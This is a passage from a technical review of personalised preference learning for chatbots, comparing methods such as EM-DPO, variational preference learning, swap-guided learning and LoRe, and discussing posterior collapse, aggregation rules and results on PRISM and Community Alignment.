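It is less clear that disagreement among users caused most of the original error. When Aouad and colleagues quadrupled the variance of the twins' tastes, the pooled model's error rose only from 63° to 66°. Much of the 63° may therefore come from the difficulty of estimating 2,880 weights, or from the training procedure. A run in which every user had the average taste would show how much of the error comes from these sources.

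The symmetry assumption also excludes many populations with user types. If 80% of users belong to one type and 20% to another, the deviations are asymmetric on every question where the types differ. In the student example, the sign estimator would wrongly rank other content above the grant information, just as the pooled model does. The estimator works best when tastes follow a bell curve and can fail when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

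A developer can partly check the assumption. If the majority always prefers the option with higher average utility, majority preferences can't form a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. A clear cycle in the data would therefore show that the assumption is false, though the absence of cycles wouldn't show that it is true.

A method that doesn't estimate the types learns more slowly than an ordinary, correctly specified model. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for rewards linear in known features, the error in the angle shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data instead of the usual four. This rate is still much faster than the known rates for estimating the full distribution of tastes, which get worse as the number of features grows.

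### Combining the types into one model

A developer who has recovered the types could give each user the model for their type. If the service doesn't know who is asking, the developer needs one model for everybody and must decide how to weigh the types against each other.

Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the reward of the worst-off type. At each training step, they find the type with the lowest average reward and adjust the language model to raise it. They compared the result with ordinary RLHF on three simulated datasets, each with two groups of users. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's, averaged over the three datasets.

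| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off type first | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, equal numbers from each group | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, ten times as many users from A | 55.0% | 45.4% |

With a single reward model, the smaller group did badly when it was heavily outnumbered. But the worst-off method learned its reward models from equal numbers of users, so the middle row is a fairer comparison. Compared with that row, its advantage for group B is about four points, which could easily be chance with only 50 prompts per dataset.

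Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest *regret*. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own ideal model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. Their training procedure repeatedly gives more weight to the types with the most regret. The largest regret was 1.73 on the country data, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO, and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 4.14. They calculated these regrets using the types EM-DPO inferred, not the planted ones, so the figures don't show how well the shared model served the planted types.

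### Can comparisons identify the worst-off type?

Shirali and colleagues' proof that only weighted sums of the types' rewards give a well-defined ranking (their Proposition 3.1) also rules out maximising the minimum. Adding a constant to one type's rewards can change which response wins:

| | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Type 2, with 10 added | 11 | 13 |

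Originally, the lowest value for any type is 1 from *a* and 2 from *b*, so the rule picks *b*. Adding 10 to type 2's values changes these minimums to 5 for *a* and 2 for *b*, so the rule picks *a*. The addition doesn't change type 2's choices, so comparisons can't determine which response the rule should pick.

The proof considers any rule f that combines the types' rewards for a response into one number and gives the same ranking whatever constants we add. If the possible rewards cover a continuous range, Shirali and colleagues argue, the difference in f between two responses can depend only on the differences in the types' rewards. It follows that f must add up across rewards, and a continuous function that does so is a weighted sum plus a constant. (Strictly, any increasing function of a weighted sum would also pass, but it ranks responses in the same order.)

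The result is convincing, but it applies only to rules that score a response using just the types' rewards for it. Regret also depends on each type's reward for its favourite response, so an added constant cancels out. In the example, type 2's regret is 2 under *a* and type 1's regret is 3 under *b*, whatever constant we add, so minimising the largest regret always picks *a*. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda count falls outside the proposition for a similar reason.

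But regret has the same weakness as Borda count. Suppose we add a response *c* that type 2 values at 8 and type 1 at −10. Type 2's regret rises to 7 for *a* and 5 for *b*, so the rule now picks *b*, even though both types value *a* and *b* as before and the rule would never choose *c*.

A developer can fix the worst-off rule in a similar way, by measuring each type's reward relative to what it got from the original chatbot. The rule then helps whichever type has gained least from training. That is a reasonable aim, but the original chatbot may already have served that type well.

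The average avoids both problems, but both it and regret rely on the assumption that people who choose more consistently care more, because both compare the size of one type's reward differences with another's. The proposition also allows unequal weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They regard the choice as a social question as well as a technical one.

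Errors in the recovered types matter more for some rules than for others. If EM puts a few careless raters in their own type, averaging gives that type little weight, but a rule that serves the worst-off type, or the one with the most regret, may let those raters determine how the chatbot treats everyone. Such a type is more likely when the developer chooses a larger K.

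## Simulated populations: variational models and why they can ignore the user

EM-DPO sorts people into a fixed number of types. *Variational preference learning* (VPL) instead describes each person by a latent vector whose entries can take any value, so the developer doesn't have to choose the number of types. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on simulated users.

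### How VPL works

VPL trains an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder takes a few comparisons from one person, labelled with that person's choices, and produces a probability distribution over the person's latent vector z. The reward model scores a response using both the text and z, so the same response can get different scores for different people.

For chatbots, the steps are:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
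2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each of the person's pairs.
3. An attention layer combines the results for all the pairs into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of z.
4. The training program draws z at random from this distribution and attaches it to the embedding of a new response. Another small network turns the result into a score.

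The encoder approximates each person's posterior in a single pass, even for someone who was not in the training data, whereas EM calculates it from the reward models. VPL needs data that shows which comparisons came from the same person.

### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each person's choices, averaged over every possible z. That average is too hard to compute, so VPL maximises

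E[log P(choices given z)] − β · KL(q(z), p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution for the person, p is the *prior* (the distribution of z before anyone has made a choice), and E is the average over vectors drawn from q.

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. It is high when the latent vector helps to predict the person's choices.

The second term is a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the divergence is

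½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1),

with the sum running over the entries of z. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 matches the prior and costs nothing. An entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs 0.82. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from drawing firm conclusions about a person from a few answers.

When β is 1, the objective can never exceed the logarithm of the probability that training would ideally maximise, so it is called the *evidence lower bound*. That probability is the average over q of P(choices given z)·p(z)/q(z). The objective above is the average of the logarithm of the same quantity, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Researchers often use a much smaller β, for which the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

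### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Poddar and colleagues found that different latent vectors produced rewards on very different scales, which made it harder to train one robot controller for all users. They illustrate this with rewards of 100 and 50, which predict the same choice as rewards of 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so strictly the example shows that the level of the rewards is arbitrary, rather than their scale.

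Consistent choices don't determine the scale. If a person always picks *a*, a lead of 5 gives that choice a 99.3% probability, and a lead of 50 gives it practically 100%. Both fit a few answers almost equally well. Occasional inconsistent choices would determine the scale, but only if the person answered many questions.

VPL addresses this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others in a comparison set, which contained 1,000 options in the robot experiments. The new score always lies between 0 and 1. It is a Borda count calculated separately for each user, so it keeps the user's ranking but loses much of the information about how strong the user's preferences are. That does little harm when a developer serves one user at a time, but averaging these scores across users would bring back the problems of Borda count.

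### Tests with simulated robots

In the robot experiments, each simulated user gave between 2 and 16 comparisons. The tasks were to steer through a maze to the user's preferred goal, place a box in one of two positions, carry a bowl to one of five places in a home, and tidy kitchen objects by material or by function.

A single reward model averaged the users' goals in the maze and sent the robot to the wrong place. VPL succeeded more often than a single reward model or distributional preference learning (DPL) in every task, and rescaling the rewards helped further. In the tidying task, accuracy rose with the number of questions, because both types of user agree about where some objects belong and those answers don't help tell the types apart. VPL needed only about half as many questions when the researchers picked the ones expected to reveal most about z.

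### Tests with simulated chatbot users

The simplest language test, *Pets*, has two types of user. Both like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. Each user supplied one to four comparisons, all between cats and dogs, so any one answer revealed the user's type.

The other tests use UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In *UF-P-2*, one type always picks the response rated more helpful and the other always picks the one rated more honest. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed or either was indifferent. Each user supplied eight comparisons. *UF-P-4* has one type for each of the four ratings, and each user supplied two to eight comparisons.

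The table shows how often each reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted new choices correctly:

| Reward model | Pets, cats against dogs | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| DPL, mean-and-variance or categorical | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama-2-7B, VPL reached 76.4% on UF-P-2.

UF-P-2 has two types of simulated users with exactly opposite preferences. Any single ranking of a pair is right for one type and wrong for the other, so the single reward model scores 50%. But one answer linked to a particular user identifies that user's type, if the model can predict which response is more helpful. Most of VPL's remaining errors may come from difficulty predicting the ratings. When Poddar and colleagues simulated only users who wanted honesty, an ordinary reward model was right 77.0% of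 the time and VPL 77.2%, though on a different set of pairs.

The eight comparisons came from a fixed pool of 100 survey questions (16 for Llama-2-7B), so the encoder could learn what each answer to each question implied without recognising helpfulness in unfamiliar text. Poddar and colleagues call the fixed survey a limitation and would like to use preferences that people express in ordinary conversation.

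VPL's settings also list β as zero for both UltraFeedback tests, which produced its best-known language results. This removes the penalty that pulls latent vectors towards the prior. A model trained this way can still predict choices well, but its uncertainty estimate for a user need not resemble a true posterior.

### Posterior collapse

With the penalty applied, the best solution may be to ignore the latent vector z. Suppose two opposed types are equally common, and people make the choice typical of their type 80% of the time. A reward model that ignores z gives every choice a probability of 50%, for an average log-likelihood of −0.69. If z reveals the type, the average rises to −0.50, a gain of 0.19 per predicted choice.

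But when β is 1, distinguishing two equally common types adds an average penalty of at least log 2, or 0.69. VPL's language version uses each vector to predict one new choice, so the gain is smaller than the penalty. A vaguer vector lowers both the penalty and the gain, and ignoring z remains the best solution. The model would have to predict four choices from each vector to offset the full penalty.

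Lowering β reduces the penalty, but training can still fail. At the start, the encoder's output is close to random, so the reward model may do better by relying on the text alone. Once the reward model ignores z, the log-likelihood no longer depends on the encoder, and even a tiny penalty gradually pulls every user's distribution towards the prior. This is called *posterior collapse*, and it leaves every user with the same distribution over z and reduces VPL to a single reward model.

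Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure in VPL. They attribute it to noisy feedback, the difficulty of compressing varied texts into one vector, and reward models that can already explain most choices from the text. To measure it, they count *active units*, the entries of z whose means vary noticeably between users.

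On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any value of β tested, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. On UF-P-2, it collapsed at the smallest of these values, but about 90% of its units were active when β was ten times larger. The size of the penalty therefore can't fully explain the collapse.

Active units don't guarantee that the vector is useful, either. In those UF-P-2 runs with 90% active units, VPL predicted 62.4% of choices correctly with one language model and 62.7% with another, compared with 62.3% and 62.6% for a single reward model. The vectors may have varied with the questions people received rather than with their answers.

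### Learning from opposite users

Kim and Kim devised a more direct test. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in every one of a user's comparisons and run the encoder again. The swapped data describe an imaginary user with opposite preferences. On *Pets*, a working encoder gave this user a mean vector close to −μ and about the same variance as before. A collapsed encoder gave the original and imaginary users the same mean and variance.

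*Swap-guided preference learning* (SPL) trains the encoder to behave like the working one. It adds a guidance loss,

½·(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η·½·(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and cos measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. The first part is zero when the means point in opposite directions, and the second part is zero when the log-variances point in the same direction. This loss depends on the person's answers even if the reward model ignores z, so it keeps pushing the encoder to use them.

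SPL also replaces the normal distribution over z with a more flexible one, by putting each draw through two further transformations. These use an extra output of the encoder, c, which SPL splits into

c_d = ½·(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½·(c + c_swap).

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. SPL uses c_d to shift the latent vector and c_s to stretch it. This split resembles the earlier division of a population into odd and symmetric parts. SPL then uses z to rescale and shift each response's embedding, which gives z more influence on the score than attaching it to the embedding would.

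With up to eight comparisons per user and β at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the accuracies were:

| Reward model | UF-P-2, Llama 3B | UF-P-2, Llama 8B | UF-P-4, Llama 3B | UF-P-4, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

Across three training runs, SPL kept an average of at least 70% of its units active at every value of β tested. It gained between four and five points over the single model on UF-P-4, but only about one point on UF-P-2.

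These figures aren't comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. A single reward model can't exceed 50% on a balanced test where two types disagree about every pair, but here it scores 62%. Kim and Kim's training set is also about seven times as large, so it probably includes many pairs that the types agree on.

SPL's guidance loss mattered less with the larger language model than with the smaller one. With the larger model, SPL reached 62.1% accuracy on UF-P-4 without the guidance loss, and the loss didn't prevent collapse when SPL lacked the flexible distribution. With the smaller model, removing the loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

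SPL also needs several comparisons from each user. When Kim and Kim gave it only two to four per user, its accuracy on UF-P-4 fell to 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for both VPL and the single model. Chatbot Arena has 2.7 votes per user, so most of SPL's advantage would probably disappear there.

The imaginary opposite users, created by swapping a user's labels, are also unrealistic outside tests like these. In the original UF-P-2, swapping the labels of someone who wants helpfulness gives exactly the choices of someone who wants honesty. But a real person's opposite would prefer wrong answers to right ones, and the encoder would have to reserve part of its latent space for these unrealistic users.

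### Borrowing a prior from other users

A standard normal prior pulls every user towards the same point. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead builds each user's prior from other users' distributions. It uses *federated learning*, in which each user's comparisons stay on that user's device, called a client, and a server combines the model updates.

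The prior for client i is a weighted sum of the other clients' distributions, Σ_j w_j·q_j(z), and each client learns its own weights. If a client gives most weight to similar clients, it is penalized little for moving towards them and away from everyone else.

The weights come from a *Gumbel-softmax*, which adds random noise to each client's log-weight and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a low "temperature" it gives one client almost all the weight, and at a higher one it blends several. Koo and colleagues use a moderate temperature, so each prior is a blend. The latent vectors stay continuous, but the server also sorts clients into two equal groups. An extra loss pulls each client's vector towards a reference point for its group.

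In their experiment, half the clients had only Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and half had only its harmlessness comparisons. A GPT model judged how often the trained chatbot's answers beat those of the original model. With Google's Gemma-2B, the win rates were:

| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO, one model for all | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
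| Federated VPL | 66.8% | 89.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| Koo and colleagues' method | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

Each evaluation used at most 30 answers, so a single win rate near 60% could be off by nine points or more, though the new method did best in every setting. The experiment's design also made the method's task easier. The researchers chose two reference points because they had planted two groups, and people who test a chatbot's harmlessness write recognisably different prompts. Each client also had more than a few comparisons. If the experiment used the whole Anthropic dataset, even 100 clients would have had more than a thousand each.

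It is also unclear how the latent vector produced these gains. In Koo and colleagues' formula, z adds fixed amounts to the scores for answering "A" and "B", whatever the two responses say. For a given client, z could therefore only favour the first or second position and could not represent a preference for helpfulness. Federated VPL also beat the single model by a wide margin, even though Koo and colleagues describe it as collapsed, so some of the improvement may come from other parts of the training.

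### Stating how uncertain the model is

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, assume that everyone's rewards combine the same K reward functions:

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k·φ_k(x, y).

Only the weights w_k differ from person to person, and they sum to 1. A strict user type would have all its weight on one function. The method, *variational reward factorization* (VRF), first turns each of a person's comparisons into a normal distribution over the latent vector. It then combines these distributions, counting the more certain ones more heavily. If one comparison gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and another gives 3 with variance 0.25, the combined estimate is 2.6 with variance 0.2.

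Each shared reward function also has a normal distribution in the latent space. The closer a person's distribution is to a function's, the larger that person's weight on the function. The prior is an equal mixture of the K functions' distributions, so the penalty doesn't pull everyone towards one centre.

VRF also makes more cautious predictions about people whose weights are spread out. Suppose a person has equal weight on two functions, one of which puts *a* ahead by 4 and the other puts *b* ahead by 2. The average lead of *a* is 1, so an ordinary model would predict *a* with probability 73%. VRF divides the lead by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance between the functions, here 9, and predicts 62%. If the person were equally likely to belong to either of two strict types, the true probability would be 55%, so the correction moves the prediction in the right direction.

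Under VRF's formula, each further comparison reduces the variance of the latent vector, even if it contradicts the earlier ones, so the variance does not measure every kind of uncertainty. For example, two equally certain comparisons that point to −3 and 3 give an estimate of 0 with half the variance of either.

PersonalLLM, one of the test datasets, simulates users by giving each a different weighting of ten existing reward models. For the most varied users, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, a single reward model 90.4% and VPL 86.6%. VPL also did worse than the single model on the two other datasets, including PRISM, which records real people's choices. On PRISM, VRF scored 61.8%, the single model 60.1% and VPL 59.2%.

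Changing the prior to a standard normal, which pulls all users towards one centre, lowered VRF's accuracy on PersonalLLM to 91.7%. Removing the penalty altogether lowered it only to 93.3%.

### Adjusting the reward model for each user

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods under the same conditions, along with a new one, preference-aligned *test-time training*. The new method uses a person's comparisons to make a small, temporary change to the reward model's weights, without an encoder.

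Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal representations of a chosen and a rejected response. In the simplified one-layer version that Wang and colleagues analyse, a new response with representation k gets an additional score proportional to

Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)·k,

with the sum running over the person's comparisons. Responses that resemble the ones the person chose go up, and responses that resemble the rejected ones go down. The sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻ acts much like a latent vector. Swapping every label reverses its sign exactly, so the method has the symmetry that SPL has to learn.

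Each simulated user supplied four comparisons from a pool of 100 survey questions. With the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accuracies were:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| The user's comparisons added to the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning a few parameters per user | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
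| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

VPL and SPL barely improved on the single model, and results with a small Llama model were similar. Yet Poddar and colleagues had reported 74.8% for VPL on UF-P-2. The use of four comparisons instead of eight can't explain much of this difference, because one answer is enough to reveal a user's type on UF-P-2. VPL can evidently work on this task, but its performance seems to depend heavily on the language model and training settings.

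The single model scored 90% on Lee and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM and 49% on this one, so the two groups must have selected very different users or pairs. This is another reason to avoid comparing numbers across papers.

Wang and colleagues also looked at why adding a user's comparisons to the prompt helped so little. They reversed the labels on some of those comparisons where doing so implied the opposite answer to the new question. With the comparisons in the prompt, the model kept its original prediction 86% of the time, whereas with test-time training it switched 78% of the time.

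Removing the comparisons cut the prompted model's accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 97% to 48%, so the model was using them. It had probably memorised which survey questions accompanied each training example and what the right answer was, which works on the training data but fails on new questions. An encoder could memorise in the same way, and its latent vectors would then differ between users without describing their tastes.

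### Collapse and non-identifiability

Test-time training reached 75% on UF-P-2 from four answers per person, so those answers do reveal the types. When a model collapses or memorises on such data, the problem is in its training, and the developer can try a different penalty, prior or architecture.

None of these changes would help if the data were not enough to identify the types. With one answer per person, for instance, VPL can't distinguish a population split into opposed camps from one of indifferent users.

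A model trained on such data may not look collapsed. If the encoder receives a person's only answer and the reward model has to predict that same answer, the latent vector z can simply encode it. The latent vectors then vary from person to person and the fit is perfect, but the model has learned nothing about how anyone would answer a second question. Developers should therefore always test the latent vector on choices that the encoder did not receive.

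If everyone has the same taste, ignoring the latent vector z is correct. But if repeated or linked answers show lasting differences between people, and VPL still predicts no better than a single reward model, the problem is probably in the training.

### Does a useful latent vector identify a type?

A latent vector can predict a person's choices well even if the population contains no distinct types, for instance if people's taste for detail varies smoothly from low to high. VPL's normal prior doesn't assume distinct types.

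The individual entries of the latent vector have no fixed meaning. If we reverse the sign of an entry in the encoder and adjust the reward model to match, every prediction stays the same, and so does the penalty under a standard normal prior. More complicated changes to the latent space can also move users' vectors closer together or further apart without changing any prediction, particularly when β is zero. Clusters in a plot of latent vectors are therefore weak evidence of types. In the published plots, the researchers could colour each point by the type they had assigned, which nobody can do for real users.

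A stronger test would replace each person's vector with the average vector of their cluster and then predict new choices. If accuracy hardly fell, a few types would describe the population adequately. A large drop would mean that differences within clusters matter too. Either way, the clusters might reflect the instructions people received or the topics they asked about.

The simulated users also make personalisation look more valuable than it may be. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 pairs of responses, and Poddar and colleagues kept only about 4,000 of them for UF-P-2. So the type that wants helpfulness and the type that wants honesty clearly disagree on about 6% of pairs. VPL's gain of 25 points on those pairs would amount to about 1.6 points across the whole dataset, even if it did no harm elsewhere. SPL's gain on Kim and Kim's larger version of UF-P-2 is similar, at one point.

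The simulated users in these tests are also unusually easy to classify. On UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, each user always follows a single rating, and the test users belong to the same two or four types as the training users. In one experiment, Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the survey answers, and VPL still beat the single model. But random errors are a milder complication than preferences that change with the topic, as when someone wants detail about medicine but brevity in a recipe.

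## Tests on real people's choices

Real users' types are unknown, so researchers hide some of each person's choices, fit the model to the rest, and count how many of the hidden choices it predicts correctly. A model can score well on this test just by predicting the choice most people would make, so the useful measure is its improvement in accuracy over a model that treats everyone alike.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

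Most of these tests use one of two public datasets that record who made each choice. The older one, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online work platform and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about a controversial subject. In each conversation, the participant wrote the opening prompt and used a slider to rate answers from up to four of 21 language models. The software recorded each slider position as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn.

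PRISM contains 27,172 sets of rated answers, with a median of 19 per person. To get pairwise choices, researchers treat the higher-rated answer as the chosen one. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people rarely judged the same answers. After the first turn, both answers came from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that these answers were more alike and got closer ratings.

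Community Alignment is a larger dataset, described by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 choices, with a median of 67 each. For each choice, a person picked the best of four responses, which gives three pairwise preferences, one for the winner over each loser. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so the dataset also shows how their opinions divide.

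The two datasets also differ in how the researchers produced the responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that language models answer too uniformly for people's values to show in their choices. They had 21 models write sets of four responses to everyday prompts, drawing each response independently. On average, 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. When they asked a model to write four responses with diverse values together, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Each Community Alignment conversation starts with three responses written this way and one ordinary response.

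They also tested how much a model could learn from PRISM if a rater always chose by a single value. GPT-4o relabelled PRISM's responses, always choosing the one closer to a given value, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The models hardly moved towards that value. When the researchers replaced PRISM's responses with deliberately varied ones, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. So even a strong and lasting difference between two people might barely show up in PRISM, because most of its pairs don't distinguish them.

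### A few shared reward directions

A model of these data doesn't have to sort people into types. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe each person by a set of weights on a few reward functions that everyone shares. A language model first turns the prompt x and response y into a list of d numbers, e(x, y). The reward for user u is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

V is a table with d rows and K columns. Each column is a direction that gives every response a score, and w_u lists how much user u cares about each of the K scores. If d is 4,096 and K is 8, each user needs eight numbers instead of 4,096. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit V and all users' weights to their choices. For a new user, the developer keeps V fixed and fits only the weights, which should take a few comparisons.

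LoRe requires each person's weights to be at least zero and sum to 1, so a strict user type has all its weight on one direction, as in Lee and colleagues' method.

It is tempting to read the directions as the tastes that divide the population, but the choices don't determine them. Suppose one direction scores detail, D, another scores formality, F, and a person has weights 3 and 1. The person's reward is

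3D + F = 2(D + F) + 1(D − F).

A model with the directions D + F and D − F and the weights 2 and 1 therefore makes exactly the same predictions. In general, we can replace V by VR and every w_u by R⁻¹w_u, where R is any K × K table that has an inverse, because

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u.

Rotating the directions is one such change. The distances between people's weights can change too, so clusters of weights are as weak a sign of types as clusters of VPL's latent vectors. Clustering people by the rewards the model predicts for them would be safer.

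LoRe's constraint rules out many of these changes, but not all. If every user is a blend of two directions, we can move one direction further from the other, and every user will still be a blend of the two, with different weights. The directions then describe people more extreme than anyone in the data. To determine the directions uniquely, a developer needs another assumption, for example that some users match each direction exactly.

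### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, change LoRe so that they can measure what the personal part contributes. They split each person's weights into

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the person's own deviation. If we set every δ_u to zero, what remains is a single reward model for the whole population. The combined directions Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u) stay the same under any change of R, so it makes sense to interpret them. The weights can also be negative, which lets two people have opposite opinions about the same direction, and a penalty discourages large values of both parts.

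The method was tested on 200 English-speaking Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each. The existing reward model used as the starting point predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%, and LoRe about 61%. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices, so it had mostly memorised them.

The three-point gain came entirely from the shared part. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point on average. Removing the penalty on the deviations didn't help, and neither did looking only at people with at least 200 or 250 pairs. The personal deviations also gave no reliable improvement on PRISM. The method found no disagreements between individuals that helped predict their choices.

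Personal weights predicted new users' choices slightly less accurately than the shared direction alone. For 60 people left out of the original fit, the shared direction predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding a deviation fitted to five of each person's pairs lowered this to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 pairs gave 66.1%.

This result could mean that the method can't detect personal tastes at all, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data to which they had added known differences in taste. When simulated users judged the same responses by different standards, one shared direction predicted 52% of choices and each user's own direction predicted 91%. The researchers also added two groups with opposed tastes to PRISM by altering the numerical descriptions of its responses. Accuracy in that test rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 pairs per user.

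In the second test, the researchers planted groups by making the two responses in each pair differ along the planted direction, by half the size of a typical difference between real responses. This shows that 15 pairs are enough to find groups when the responses differ clearly on whatever divides people. It doesn't show that PRISM's original responses differ this clearly, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues dispute. Community Alignment has more varied responses, so its null result is harder to explain by a lack of variety. But the method could still miss tastes that depend on the topic, or that aren't a weighted sum of the numbers this particular language model uses to describe a response.

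The comparison also uncovered an error in LoRe's published code. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected ones. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by punctuation alone. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, and they report that LoRe's developers privately confirmed that the bug had affected the original figures. Testing on held-out choices had not exposed the error because they had the same formatting difference as the training data.

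### Shrinking towards the population mean

When a person has given only a few answers, the weights that best fit those answers are mostly noise. The usual remedy, called *shrinkage*, is to start everyone's weights at the population mean and move them away from it only as far as each person's answers justify.

The arithmetic is easiest when each answer is a noisy measurement of one taste. If that taste has variance A across people and each measurement has noise with variance B, the best estimate after n answers moves

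nA / (nA + B)

of the way from the population mean to the person's own average. Suppose A is 1 and B is 9. Three answers move the estimate a quarter of the way, and 27 answers move it three quarters of the way. If people hardly differ, A is close to zero and everyone should stay near the mean however much they answer.

Pairwise choices don't give measurements of this kind, but a penalty has the same effect. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, use it for people choosing between two generated images. They score each image on 50 visual dimensions, give user u the weights G + b_u, and maximise

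Σ log σ((G + b_u)·Δs) − γ·Σ_u |b_u|²,

where Δs is the difference in scores between the chosen and rejected images. G is shared, and γ sets how strongly the penalty pulls each person's deviation b_u towards zero.

Among 631 real users, personal weights raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points over shared weights, depending on how many pairs each person had supplied. For people with 31 to 60 training pairs, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.1%. Fitting G and the deviations together added about one percentage point for people with 21 to 30 pairs and nothing for those with 11 to 20. But the method it was compared with also pulled each person's weights towards a common set, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of that shrinkage.

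Tastes in images may be more consistent than tastes in text. Someone who likes muted colours can apply that preference to almost any pair of pictures, whereas a taste for formal prose matters only for some prompts. The tests also differ in how they hold out choices. Bai and colleagues held out individual pairs, while Eldagla and colleagues held out whole turns of a conversation. With individual pairs, a user's training and test pairs may share a prompt, so some of the gain Bai and colleagues found could come from what the user wanted for that prompt.

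Shrinking towards a single mean suits a population whose tastes follow a bell curve. If 80% of people prefer *a* by 2 and 20% prefer *b* by 2, the mean is a preference of 1.2 for *a*, which nobody holds. A member of the minority who has answered only a few questions then looks like a mild supporter of *a*. A mixture model would instead raise the probability that this person belongs to the minority.

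### Own vector against somebody else's

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers people's values from surveys. Its encoder, which builds on VPL and uses SPL's protection against posterior collapse, turns a person's answers into a latent vector of 32 numbers. A second network converts this into a *steering vector*, which the system adds to a language model's internal state to change the model's answers. The language model, Llama-3-8B, stays the same for everyone.

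The researchers had held back some of that person's answers, and they then asked the steered model the same questions. They compared steering with the person's own latent vector, the average vector, and the vector of another person chosen at random.

| Data | Own vector | Average vector | Another person's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 848 people | 64.9% | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| PrimeX, 858 people | 63.3% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
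| Food2D, 300 simulated users | 61.4% | 50.4% | 49.4% |

The World Values Survey respondents were British or American, and the encoder received about 130 answers from each. For PrimeX, a survey of Americans, the encoder received 18 answers about beliefs such as whether the world is safe or meaningful. The model had to predict opinions about subjects such as medicine and science.

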